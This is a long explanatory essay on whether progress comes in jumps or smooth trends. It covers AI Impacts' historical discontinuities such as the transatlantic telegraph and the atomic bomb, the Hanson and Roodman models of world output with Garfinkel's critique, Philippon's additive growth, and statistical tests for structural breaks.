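The choice of windows affects the 79.3% figure most. Every window begins with an advance, so its first year always has a large gain. If the windows began in arbitrary years, the first year would supply about a third of the gain on average, however jumpy progress was, because a jump would be equally likely to fall in any of the three years. The figure therefore means that little further improvement usually follows within two years of a large gain. It isn't the share of all progress in electronics that comes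 in jumps, and M'Hamdi and Jeong warn against reading it that way.

Varying the 1.26-fold threshold between about 1.12-fold and 2-fold left the share of episodes lasting one year between 72.4% and 82.8%. At 2.5-fold, all 18 remaining episodes lasted one year. Larger episodes were not significantly longer, and a larger first gain did not significantly change the share of improvement that came in the next two years. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact threshold, but these checks can't remove the effects of yearly data, the rule that the frontier never falls, or the choice of windows.

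Old products remained on offer after the frontier moved. For a typical capability among the 29, only 1.46% of product records came within 25% of the frontier of their time. Under punctuated equilibrium, too, an old species can survive alongside a new one. However, the catalogues list only what was on offer, not sales or prices.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict advances in the 204 capabilities. A simple model used four facts about the frontier's history, such as its recent change and the time since its last advance. A second model added twenty facts about the market, including the number of products and the competition between manufacturers. They trained both models on earlier years and tested them on each year from 2005 to 2023.

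Each model's score was how often it ranked a capability that was about to advance above one that was not. Guessing would score 0.5. The extra information lowered the score by 0.042 on average and made it worse in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave an advance a 20% to 30% chance, one followed only 10.7% of the time. Adding twenty weak predictors to a model with few advances to learn from can easily make it worse, so this result doesn't show that markets have no influence on progress.

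M'Hamdi and Jeong also found little sign that a capability becomes more likely to advance after a long wait. The chance of an advance varied slightly with the time since the last one, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when they allowed the general rate of progress to change slowly over the decades.

### Counting how many years early a result came

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched a much wider range of history for sudden jumps, because it wanted to know how likely AI is to make one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collects the results, which the group last substantially updated in 2020. Its measure of a jump, or discontinuity, is how many years early a result came compared with the previous trend:

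years early = (new value − last value) / (previous gain per year) − (years since the last value)

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of how to measure a jump in years of progress. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now jumps to 800, the 200 extra units represent 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the result came 95 years early. If the trend is exponential, the same calculation uses logarithms.

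AI Impacts' formula subtracts the time that has passed, so a long plateau followed by a step back up to the old trend doesn't count as a jump. M'Hamdi and Jeong would count that step as an advance, so a technology could be a clear case of punctuated equilibrium in their study but show no jump in AI Impacts'.

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, also depends heavily on how fast the technology was already improving. If performance had been rising by 0.1% a year, an improvement of just over 10% would be a century of progress. At 10% a year, a century of progress is a factor of nearly 14,000. A technology improving that fast can hardly ever make a hundred-year jump, since even a thousandfold improvement overnight would be only 72 years of progress.

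AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years of progress moderate and jumps of 100 years or more large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new result fell well outside it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarized the findings from 37 trends (38 in the final count). Ten events caused large robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Years early |
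|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached by an object | 227 |
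| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Five more events caused moderate robust jumps: the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), metal pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). Another 48 events came at least ten years early, and often a hundred, but the earlier trends were too sparse or irregular for this to be remarkable. For example, two early cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look more than a thousand years early, but AI Impacts suspects it doesn't know about the machines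 that came before them.

The size of a jump depends on which past trend it is compared with. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, a record that had barely risen since the pyramids, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time. Many tall cathedral spires had been built and lost since the pyramids, so the second record had fallen and risen again, and its recent trend was much steeper.

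### The transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first transatlantic cable reduced this to hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend, but this figure applies only to a 140-character message, a length the researchers say they chose somewhat arbitrarily.

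The cable's signal was so weak that operators had to repeat and confirm it many times. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. At the speed of Buchanan's reply, the limit would have been closer to 3,400 words. By either estimate, the cable greatly sped up short news but not long reports.

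The size of the jump, measured in years of earlier progress, also depends on whether the earlier trend is linear or exponential. Suppose that ships took 10 days to deliver a message and were getting faster by 2% a year, and that a short telegram took 4 hours, which is 60 times as fast. Ships would have needed 2,950 years to match the telegraph if their yearly gain stayed at 2% of their original speed, but about 207 years if they got 2% faster each year than the year before. Both jumps are large, but for the same telegraph the first is about fourteen times the second.

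The date of the jump is less clear than it appears in the table. The 1858 cable failed after a few weeks because an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the signal and ruined the insulation. For the next eight years, messages went by ship again. This relapse doesn't appear in a series of records, which never falls. A series of the fastest service available at the time would have jumped in 1858, fallen back within weeks, and jumped for good in 1866.

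A broader measure would also have moved the break. The electric telegraph was already carrying messages on land in the 1840s, so AI Impacts had expected a record limited to the Atlantic to be more likely to jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the bandwidth-distance product, which combines how much information a system can carry with how far. AI Impacts warns that the page contains uncorrected errors but thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion.

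### Ranges, thresholds and predictable jumps

Aircraft made a similar jump when they crossed the Atlantic nonstop in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. The jump was large because planes had been getting steadily faster for 16 years before one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to set a transatlantic record. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had been able to cross the ocean at its speed of about 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, since the fastest liners averaged roughly that speed in 1909.

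Intercontinental missiles were certain to bring a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic as soon as they worked. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to start fast enough to coast the rest of the way. Grace estimates that crossing the Atlantic this way requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest plane on AI Impacts' list before the missile flew at 288. Someone plotting the speed and range of rockets could have predicted a huge jump, and perhaps roughly when it would come, but someone plotting only the fastest Atlantic crossings would have had no warning.

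### The atomic bomb

Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT, for gunpowder, to about twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend, if that trend was exponential.

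With the rounded figures, a fourfold rise in 1,000 years is exponential growth of about 0.14% a year. At that rate, the 2,250-fold rise from 2 to 4,500 takes about 5,600 years, somewhat less than AI Impacts found with its more exact data. A straight line rising 1.5 points per thousand years would take three million years to reach 4,500. AI Impacts reports only that a straight line, or an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. Whichever trend one assumes, the bomb is a large jump in power per kilogram, though the size of the jump depends on the trend.

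The conclusion changes when the measure is explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimated the cost, in 2014 dollars, of a ton of TNT or an equivalent explosion.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| 3,000 modern warheads, as planned in 2013 | $400 |

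By this measure the first atomic bombs were no better than ordinary explosives, and possibly worse. The estimates are rough, and AI Impacts had no long series of earlier prices, so it couldn't calculate a jump in either direction. The figures for ordinary explosives also leave out the casing, fuse and assembly, which makes them look cheaper. The estimates don't include the cost of delivery either, though one plane with an atomic bomb could do as much damage as a fleet with ordinary ones. A full estimate of cost per unit of destruction might look quite different, even for 1945.

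AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress tends to be smooth on the measures people care about most. If many people are trying to lower a cost, they probably find most of the small improvements before anyone finds a large one. But the atomic bomb is only one case, and the missing price history makes it weak evidence.

The wider collection offers some support. AI Impacts divided its trends into product features, such as the size of a ship, and other kinds of measure. It found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in the 16 trends for product features and 0.7 in the other 22. But four closely related trends for the height of structures had five to eight jumps each, and two for the size of navy ships had 17 between them. These six trends account for at least half of the 73 jumps in product features, so the comparison rests on far fewer independent cases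 than it seems to.

### How the cases were chosen

To find jumps, AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching Google for images of abrupt-looking graphs. It then chose trends based partly on how likely they seemed to contain a jump and partly on whether it could find data. About fifty suggestions are still unexamined or unfinished.

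Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are among technologies in general. The limit is loose because the researchers studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The general proportion could be far below 32%, and these data can't show how far.

The trends that turned out smooth are more informative, because people had suspected them of jumping too. Eighteen of the 38 had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, where it replaced a drug that worked about as well but was much more unpleasant to take. AI Impacts' best guess is that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 put cotton cleaned per worker 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the trend is noisy and the data are poor. The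 printing press coincided with a large jump in the number of books, but the data have only one point every 50 or 100 years, and nearby centuries had jumps almost as large. The growth rate changed more clearly, with the number of books doubling every 104 years before printing and every 43 years afterwards.

### After the jump

A change in the rate of progress would make forecasters expect further fast progress, while a jump in level alone would not. Grace found sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Explosives also entered a period of very fast progress. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times the power of TNT, up from 4,500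 times in 1945, or growth of about 60% a year.

Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in growth rate a quick observation that needs checking. Part of it may come from the method. If a record had been improving by 1% a year, then began improving by 20% a year with no jump, and the next data point came five years later, the record would have risen by a factor of about 2.5. AI Impacts' formula would put it 87 years ahead of trend. With sparse data, a change in growth rate alone can therefore look like a jump, making the two seem to go together.

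Other jumps were not followed by further progress. After the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders broke the height record four more times within about a century and reached 146.5 metres, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. This burst followed by stasis matches the pattern that punctuated equilibrium describes in fossils. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, had a small payload and needed frequent new barrels. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time and that nobody had thought it worthwhile.

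The *Great Eastern* is the hardest case to judge. The ship, designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any before it. AI Impacts had no continuous series for the world's largest ships, so it used the largest British warships as a stand-in. If their size grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend.

But a hyperbolic curve fit the warships' sizes much more closely. On that curve, none of the warships was more than ten years early, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The curve reached infinity in the late 1860s, so no ship of any size launched in 1858 could have been much more than a decade early. A hyperbolic curve stops being useful close to the date when it reaches infinity, because it predicts every possible size by then.

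By many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*, although extrapolating the hyperbola in 1858 would have predicted far larger ships within a few years. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, lost money for years, and ended up laying telegraph cables, including the successful 1866 cable.

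## World output since prehistory: separate growth eras or one accelerating curve

The hyperbola fitted to British warships is less famous than the one fitted to gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) puts gross world product at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, at 1990 prices, assuming that 4 million people each lived on the equivalent of $400 a year. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much. The first doublings took thousands of years, while the latest took 19, from 2000 to 2019.

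There are two accounts of how growth in world output sped up. In one, history consists of a few eras, each with its own steady percentage growth rate, and the rate jumped when people took up farming and again when they took up industry. This resembles punctuated equilibrium, except that the quiet stretches have constant growth instead of no growth. In the other, the growth rate has always tended to rise with the size of the economy, and the two revolutions are bumps on one accelerating curve, not real jumps.

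### Hunting, farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the first reading in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised several times in 2000. The version of May 2000 uses 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC. Hanson treated the economy as a mixture of three "modes", each of which grows exponentially at its own rate. If x is the output of an old mode and y that of a new one, the total is

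C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the outputs of the two modes simply add. When a is very large, total output is almost equal to that of the larger mode, so the economy switches abruptly once the new mode overtakes the old. When a is small, the modes depend on each other and the switch is slow.

Differentiating the formula shows that the total growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a/(x^a + y^a) on the new mode. Since y/x grows exponentially, this weight follows a logistic curve, so each revolution in Hanson's model is an S-curve in the growth rate. The growth rate takes 4.4/(a × the gap between the two modes' annual rates) years to go from 10% to 90% of the way from the old rate to the new one. The last column below gives this time.

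| Mode | Doubling time | Overtook the previous mode | Exponent a | 10% to 90% of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | | | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 | about 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 | about 430 years |

The switch to farming counts as sharp and the switch to industry as slow, although the latter takes far fewer years, because each is measured against the growth rate of the new mode. The switch to farming took less than three doubling times of the farming economy, while the switch to industry takes nearly 70 doubling times of the industrial economy. With an exponent of 1, the switch to industry would have been over in about 40 years. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry, and industry improved farming.

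The date of 2020 is odd, since few people would say that industry overtook farming so recently. Hanson suggests that the fastest-growing part of the economy may be narrower than factories, and that the new mode might be organized science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

Hanson's model differed from the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. His model has eight adjustable parameters (a starting level and a growth rate for each mode, plus two exponents), while a hyperbola has only two or three. The better fit would still easily justify the extra parameters if the 54 data points were independent, but historians built many of the early estimates from one another.

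Hanson then extrapolated to the next mode. Each new mode had shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240, counting the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. If the next one did the same, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of Hanson's later version gives a similar estimate, "days, not years". But in June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* had forecast a doubling time between one month and four years. A simple sum of four exponentials fits the series with an error of 1.8%, almost as well as the three-mode model, and implies a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. So the forecast of weeks depends on the formula for combining modes as well as on the data.

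The timing is less certain still. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson also refitted the model using only the data up to 1900. The refitted model gave nearly the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but put industry's takeover in 2060 and forecast 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, when actual growth was 37-fold.

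Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, made the more basic objection that three switches to faster modes are too few to establish a rule. If switches to faster and slower modes were equally likely, three in a row would all be to faster modes one time in eight.

### More people, more ideas

The second reading starts from a theory of why growth should speed up. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued in 1960 that people, unlike simple organisms, can copy one another's innovations, so a larger population should grow faster. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer turned this into an economic model with two main assumptions:

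1. Better technology feeds more people, and population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. Population therefore grows in step with technology.
2. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. The percentage growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.

Together they make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the simplest hyperbola. Roodman, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, used a more general form, in which Y is output and s and B are constants:

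(dY/dt)/Y = sY^B

This is exponential growth when B = 0 and Kremer's hyperbola when B = 1. Kremer's estimates of B for population were between 1.0 and 1.2. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates it at 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC.

Any B above zero implies infinite output at a finite date, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. For B = 0.55 the fraction is 2^(−0.55), or about 0.68. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the next should take 13, the one after that 9, then 6, then 4. Even infinitely many such intervals add up to only 41 years, so output would become infinite by 2060.

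When Roodman plotted the series with a logarithmic axis for output, it still curved upward, as hyperbolic growth does. In another chart he made the time axis logarithmic too, counting the years left until 2047, so that the stretch from 10,000 to 1,000 years before that date is as wide as the one from 100 to 10. On that chart the points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples". But the biologist Edward Deevey had drawn population on similar axes in 1960 and seen three waves, for toolmaking, farming and industry, so looking at the chart can't settle whether the waves matter.

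### Adding random shocks

Most earlier studies fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated deviations from it as errors with no later effect. That is wrong in a model where growth depends on size, because a plague also removes the ideas its victims would have had and so delays later growth. Roodman adapted mathematics that economists use to price stock options, in which random shocks hit the growth rate at every instant and their effects carry forward. The method also handles uneven gaps between dates, which matters because the first two points in the series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. As the fossil data showed, growth rates measured over unequal intervals can mislead.

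The fitted model can generate alternative histories. Starting from 10,000 BC, one simulated economy out of 20 takes off by 3000 BC, and others still have not by AD 5000. Roodman imagines that in the early one somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible. Instead, starting from 2019, the model reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. This probability assumes the model is true. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He takes this result as a sign that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as limits on energy. When he let economic activity use up natural resources in a related model, output shot up and then collapsed to zero.

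Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and checking where the actual value for that date fell among the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the fits for those two dates included the earlier surge. The four values since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered at random. As Roodman acknowledges, three high values in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the past.

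The smooth curve also depends on measuring total output. When Roodman fitted the same model to output per person, the typical simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC. Income per person hardly moved for thousands of years and then soared, which looks like a jump on any plot. Supporters of the smooth reading reply that early technical progress went into feeding more people. *The False Calm Before Steam*, a post in the economist Brad De Long's newsletter, quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias making this point in November 2025, and Roots of Progress' *The Flywheel* argues for total output on the same grounds. This is a good reason to prefer the total, but it means that the output series mainly tracks population for most of history.

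### How good the early figures are

De Long was the first to estimate world output back to 1 million BC, and most of Hanson's series comes from his estimates. He had no prices or wages for early periods, so he inferred income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per person rose by about $1,165 for each extra percentage point of population growth, and he applied this relation to estimates of ancient population. By this method, income per person rose from $404 in AD 1 to $494 in 1000. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

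Roodman used Maddison's figures from AD 1 onward and filled in missing dates by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption makes income fall during the Black Death, when historians think surviving Europeans got richer. He describes these weaknesses himself.

The population figures are less reliable. Most researchers take them from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." A widely used database gives uncertainties of 100% either way for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700. Sources rarely disagree by more than 30%, but that is because their authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

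There is almost no evidence for the hunting era. Hanson replaced Deevey's old guesses with two newer estimates, 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in about 750,000 BC. These imply that the population doubled about every 220,000 years, very close to the 224,000 years of his hunting mode. The first number comes from genetic evidence about the size of a breeding population, which can be much smaller than the total. The second seems to contain an arithmetical error. Roodman multiplied the area and density given in Kenneth Weiss's 1984 paper and got 9.65 million people, and Weiss readily accepted that there was probably a mistake. With 9.65 million, there would have been more than twice as many people in 750,000 BC as in 10,000 BC, and no steady hunting mode.

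### Garfinkel's criticism

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel challenged the smooth reading, which claims that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

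He also argued that the usual test can't distinguish a single jump in growth from continuous acceleration. Suppose an economy didn't grow at all until 1700 and then grew by 2% a year. Fitting its growth rate to a power of its size over the whole period would give an exponent well above zero, although growth sped up only once. To tell the two apart, one has to leave out the Industrial Revolution and look for acceleration before it.

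Garfinkel estimated the exponent from the population data, starting in 10,000 BC and adding one date at a time. It was not significantly above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, its plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both exponential and fairly strong hyperbolic growth. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent became significantly positive, but mostly because of one data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without that point, the acceleration disappeared.

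Archaeologists also estimate past populations by counting the charcoal samples and human remains that date from each period. In many regions, these counts show a burst of population growth around the time intensive farming began, then a flat stretch or a decline, which looks more like a series of jumps than a smooth curve. However, Garfinkel worked from published graphs and put the chance that such data can't distinguish the two patterns at about one in three.

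His other arguments come from history. Most economic historians treat the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth worked, though they disagree about when English growth began. It happened in Britain, while China had something like 30 times as many people and, by the usual account, little technical progress at the time. If the number of people drives the number of ideas, one would expect the reverse. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which set a rough ceiling on output per person.

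In a long reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration. By the standard estimates, population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise, not far from the accepted figure. Much of the case for acceleration before industry therefore depends on how many people were alive in AD 1.

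Christiano still preferred the smooth reading. Three exponentials need many more parameters than one noisy curve, and they are a poor fit to the data since 1500, which are the best we have. He thought people take the eras seriously mainly because of the traditional story about revolutions, which rests on evidence no better than the population figures Garfinkel dismissed. He also pointed out that the takeoff dates in Roodman's simulations vary by 500 years or more, so China's lag of a few centuries behind Europe would be ordinary noise.

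Roodman's reply pointed out a gap in Garfinkel's argument, and Garfinkel agreed. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, but any B above zero makes growth accelerate and output reach infinity at a finite date, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Roodman also objected that Hanson's modes have no mechanism behind them. Taken literally, Hanson's formula has each mode growing at its own rate since the beginning. Industry, which doubles every 6.3 years, would then have doubled about 1,900 times since 10,000 BC, so its output at that date would have been smaller than today's by a factor with over 570 digits. Hanson had suggested that a mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density. That is more sensible, but his formula doesn't include it.

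Garfinkel and Roodman both ended up less certain than their papers' titles suggest. Garfinkel considers the two readings about equally plausible and says we are mostly ignorant. Roodman is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* defends acceleration but calls the data only a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit". I would weigh the two readings as Garfinkel does for the period before 1500, where neither has evidence that could hold up under a factor-of-two error.

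### Growth by constant amounts

In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon questions both sides' assumption that growth within an era is at least exponential. He found that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year ever since. That was 2.45% growth at first, but only about 1.2% by the late 1980s, when productivity had doubled.

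Philippon fitted an exponential model and a straight line to the years 1947 to 1983, then used each to forecast 1984 to 2019. Both fitted the first period equally well, but the exponential forecast for the second was much too high, while the straight line stayed close. Across 23 countries and 129 years, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the straight line's. Output per hour still curves upward in Philippon's model, because workers also get more capital, but its percentage growth rate slowly falls toward zero.

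The size of the yearly step has changed only rarely. In the United States, Philippon finds one change in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale. For the period before 1890, he uses British income per person and finds two, one between 1650 and 1700 and one around 1830. This supports separate eras, at least since 1600, though growth is linear within his eras and exponential within Hanson's. Philippon also finds that a model's fit to past data is almost no guide to how well it will forecast. This is a problem for curves fitted to world output, because the transition to farming cannot be repeated to test them.

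### Growth since 1960

Both models can also be tested on world output, because they predict how fast it should have grown in recent decades. The table compares Hanson's three modes with a smooth hyperbola that has Roodman's B of 0.55 and reaches infinity in 2047. The growth rates are calculated from the models' formulas.

| | 1960 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's three modes | 3.9% a year | 5.5% a year |
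| Hyperbola reaching infinity in 2047 | 2.1% a year | 6.7% a year |
| Actual growth | about 5% in the 1960s | 3.7% from 2000 to 2019 |

Both models predict rising growth over those sixty years, but growth fell, and the hyperbola's error is larger. Its predicted date for infinite output has also moved later, from a median of 2031 when Roodman used data ending in 2000 to 2047 when he used data ending in 2019. He reposted the technical paper in May 2026, but its text is still dated June 2020 and its data still end in 2019. On a smooth path to infinity in 2047, output in 2025 would have been about 55% above its 2019 level, but it actually rose by about a fifth.

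Supporters of the smooth reading argue that growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer leads to more people, and so to more ideas and still more output. The world population growth rate has halved since its peak in the 1960s. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this explanation to reconcile 10,000 years of acceleration with about 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the richest economies. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that the growth process changed.

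Separate growth eras fit the slowdown better, but only if the industrial era's doubling time is closer to 20 years than to Hanson's 6.3. If growth comes in constant steps, as Philippon proposes, percentage growth in the leading economies should fall without any change of regime, which would explain part of the slowdown. His data reveal little about world output, to which poor countries have added a great deal by catching up.

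### What a forecaster would see coming

The choice affects how much warning to expect of another acceleration. On the hyperbola above, growth reaches 10% a year about 18 years before the date when output becomes infinite, 20% about nine years before and 30% about six years before. Anyone following the statistics would see well over a decade of growth plainly faster than ever before. Under this reading, the lack of any such rise so far is evidence against an explosion in the next few years.

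On Hanson's reading, there would be much less warning. He sketched a scenario in which a new growth mode first shows up in the figures in 2041. Growth that year is 6% faster than before, or about 4.24% instead of 4%, and in 2040 it is less than 0.4% faster. Ordinary recessions and recoveries would hide both changes. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. If this reading is right, steady growth today is no reassurance that a new mode is far off, and the past gives only a vague idea of when one would begin.

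A forecaster who believes in separate growth eras would do better to watch parts of the economy than total output, because a new mode of growth should already be growing at close to its final speed while it is still small. It would be hard to identify, though, because most fast-growing industries slow down long before they change the whole economy. Christiano thinks AI could produce a jump of this kind. If automated production doubled every one or two years, by the time it made up a tenth of the economy it would be adding about five percentage points a year to growth, and a year or two later about ten.

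## When English growth began, and how a break is dated

The records of world output before 1500 are too poor to show whether growth came in jumps or built up gradually. England has much better records, with wage and population estimates going back to the thirteenth century, so economists can try to date the start of growth there. They need a statistical test for breaks, and the result can depend heavily on how they use the test. The clearest example is a long argument about output in the United States.

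### Fixing the date or searching for it

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. First, fit one line to the whole series and add up the squared distances between the line and the data. Call this sum S₁. Then fit separate lines before and after the date and add up the squared distances again, which gives S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is bigger than chance would produce:

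F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of quantities that describe each line, which is two for a sloping line and one for a flat one. Suppose we have 100 yearly growth rates and want to know whether average growth changed in a particular year. The lines are flat, so k = 1. If S₁ is 106 and S₂ is 100, F is about 5.9. Without a break, F would exceed 3.9 only 5% of the time, so we would usually conclude that average growth changed.

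That conclusion holds only if we picked the year without looking at the series. If we try every year and keep the one with the highest F, even pure noise will usually produce a fairly high value. Richard Quandt proposed using this highest F as a test in 1960, and Donald Andrews worked out general thresholds for it in 1993 (Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*). When the search covers the middle 70% of the series, the threshold rises from 3.9 to about 8.7, and our 5.9 no longer counts as evidence of a break. A researcher who searched but kept the old threshold would find a break in roughly a third of series that have none.

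In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone chose a break date without looking at the data. An economist who tests for a break in 1929 hasn't tested every year, but already knows what happened to output that year.

### The dispute over American output

When output falls 10% in a slump, it may or may not fully recover. If it fluctuates around a trend that rises by 3% a year, it should eventually return to that trend and be about 34% above its pre-slump level after ten years. If output is a random walk with upward drift, the best forecast is normal growth from the lower level, which would put it only about 21% above its pre-slump level after ten years.

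In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long annual series for the United States, including output, prices, wages and employment. They checked whether each series tended to grow faster when it was below its trend and more slowly when it was above, as a series with a stable trend does. *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, a survey by James Stock, reports that for 13 of the 14 they couldn't reject a random walk, in which shocks have permanent effects. The result mattered for theories of recessions because most economists thought that monetary policy affects output only temporarily. If most shocks to output are permanent, they probably come from something else, such as technology.

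Pierre Perron offered another explanation in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989). If output follows a steady trend and then drops once to a lower one, a single straight line through the whole series will leave output on one side of the line for decades at a time. Output will then seem to have no tendency to return to the line, like a random walk. Perron therefore allowed one break in the trend, at the 1929 crash in the long series and after the 1973 oil shock in postwar output. For postwar output, he let the slope of the trend change at the break, a model that *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* describes in detail. He rejected the random walk for ten of Nelson and Plosser's 13 series and concluded that the crash and the oil shock were the only shocks with lasting effects.

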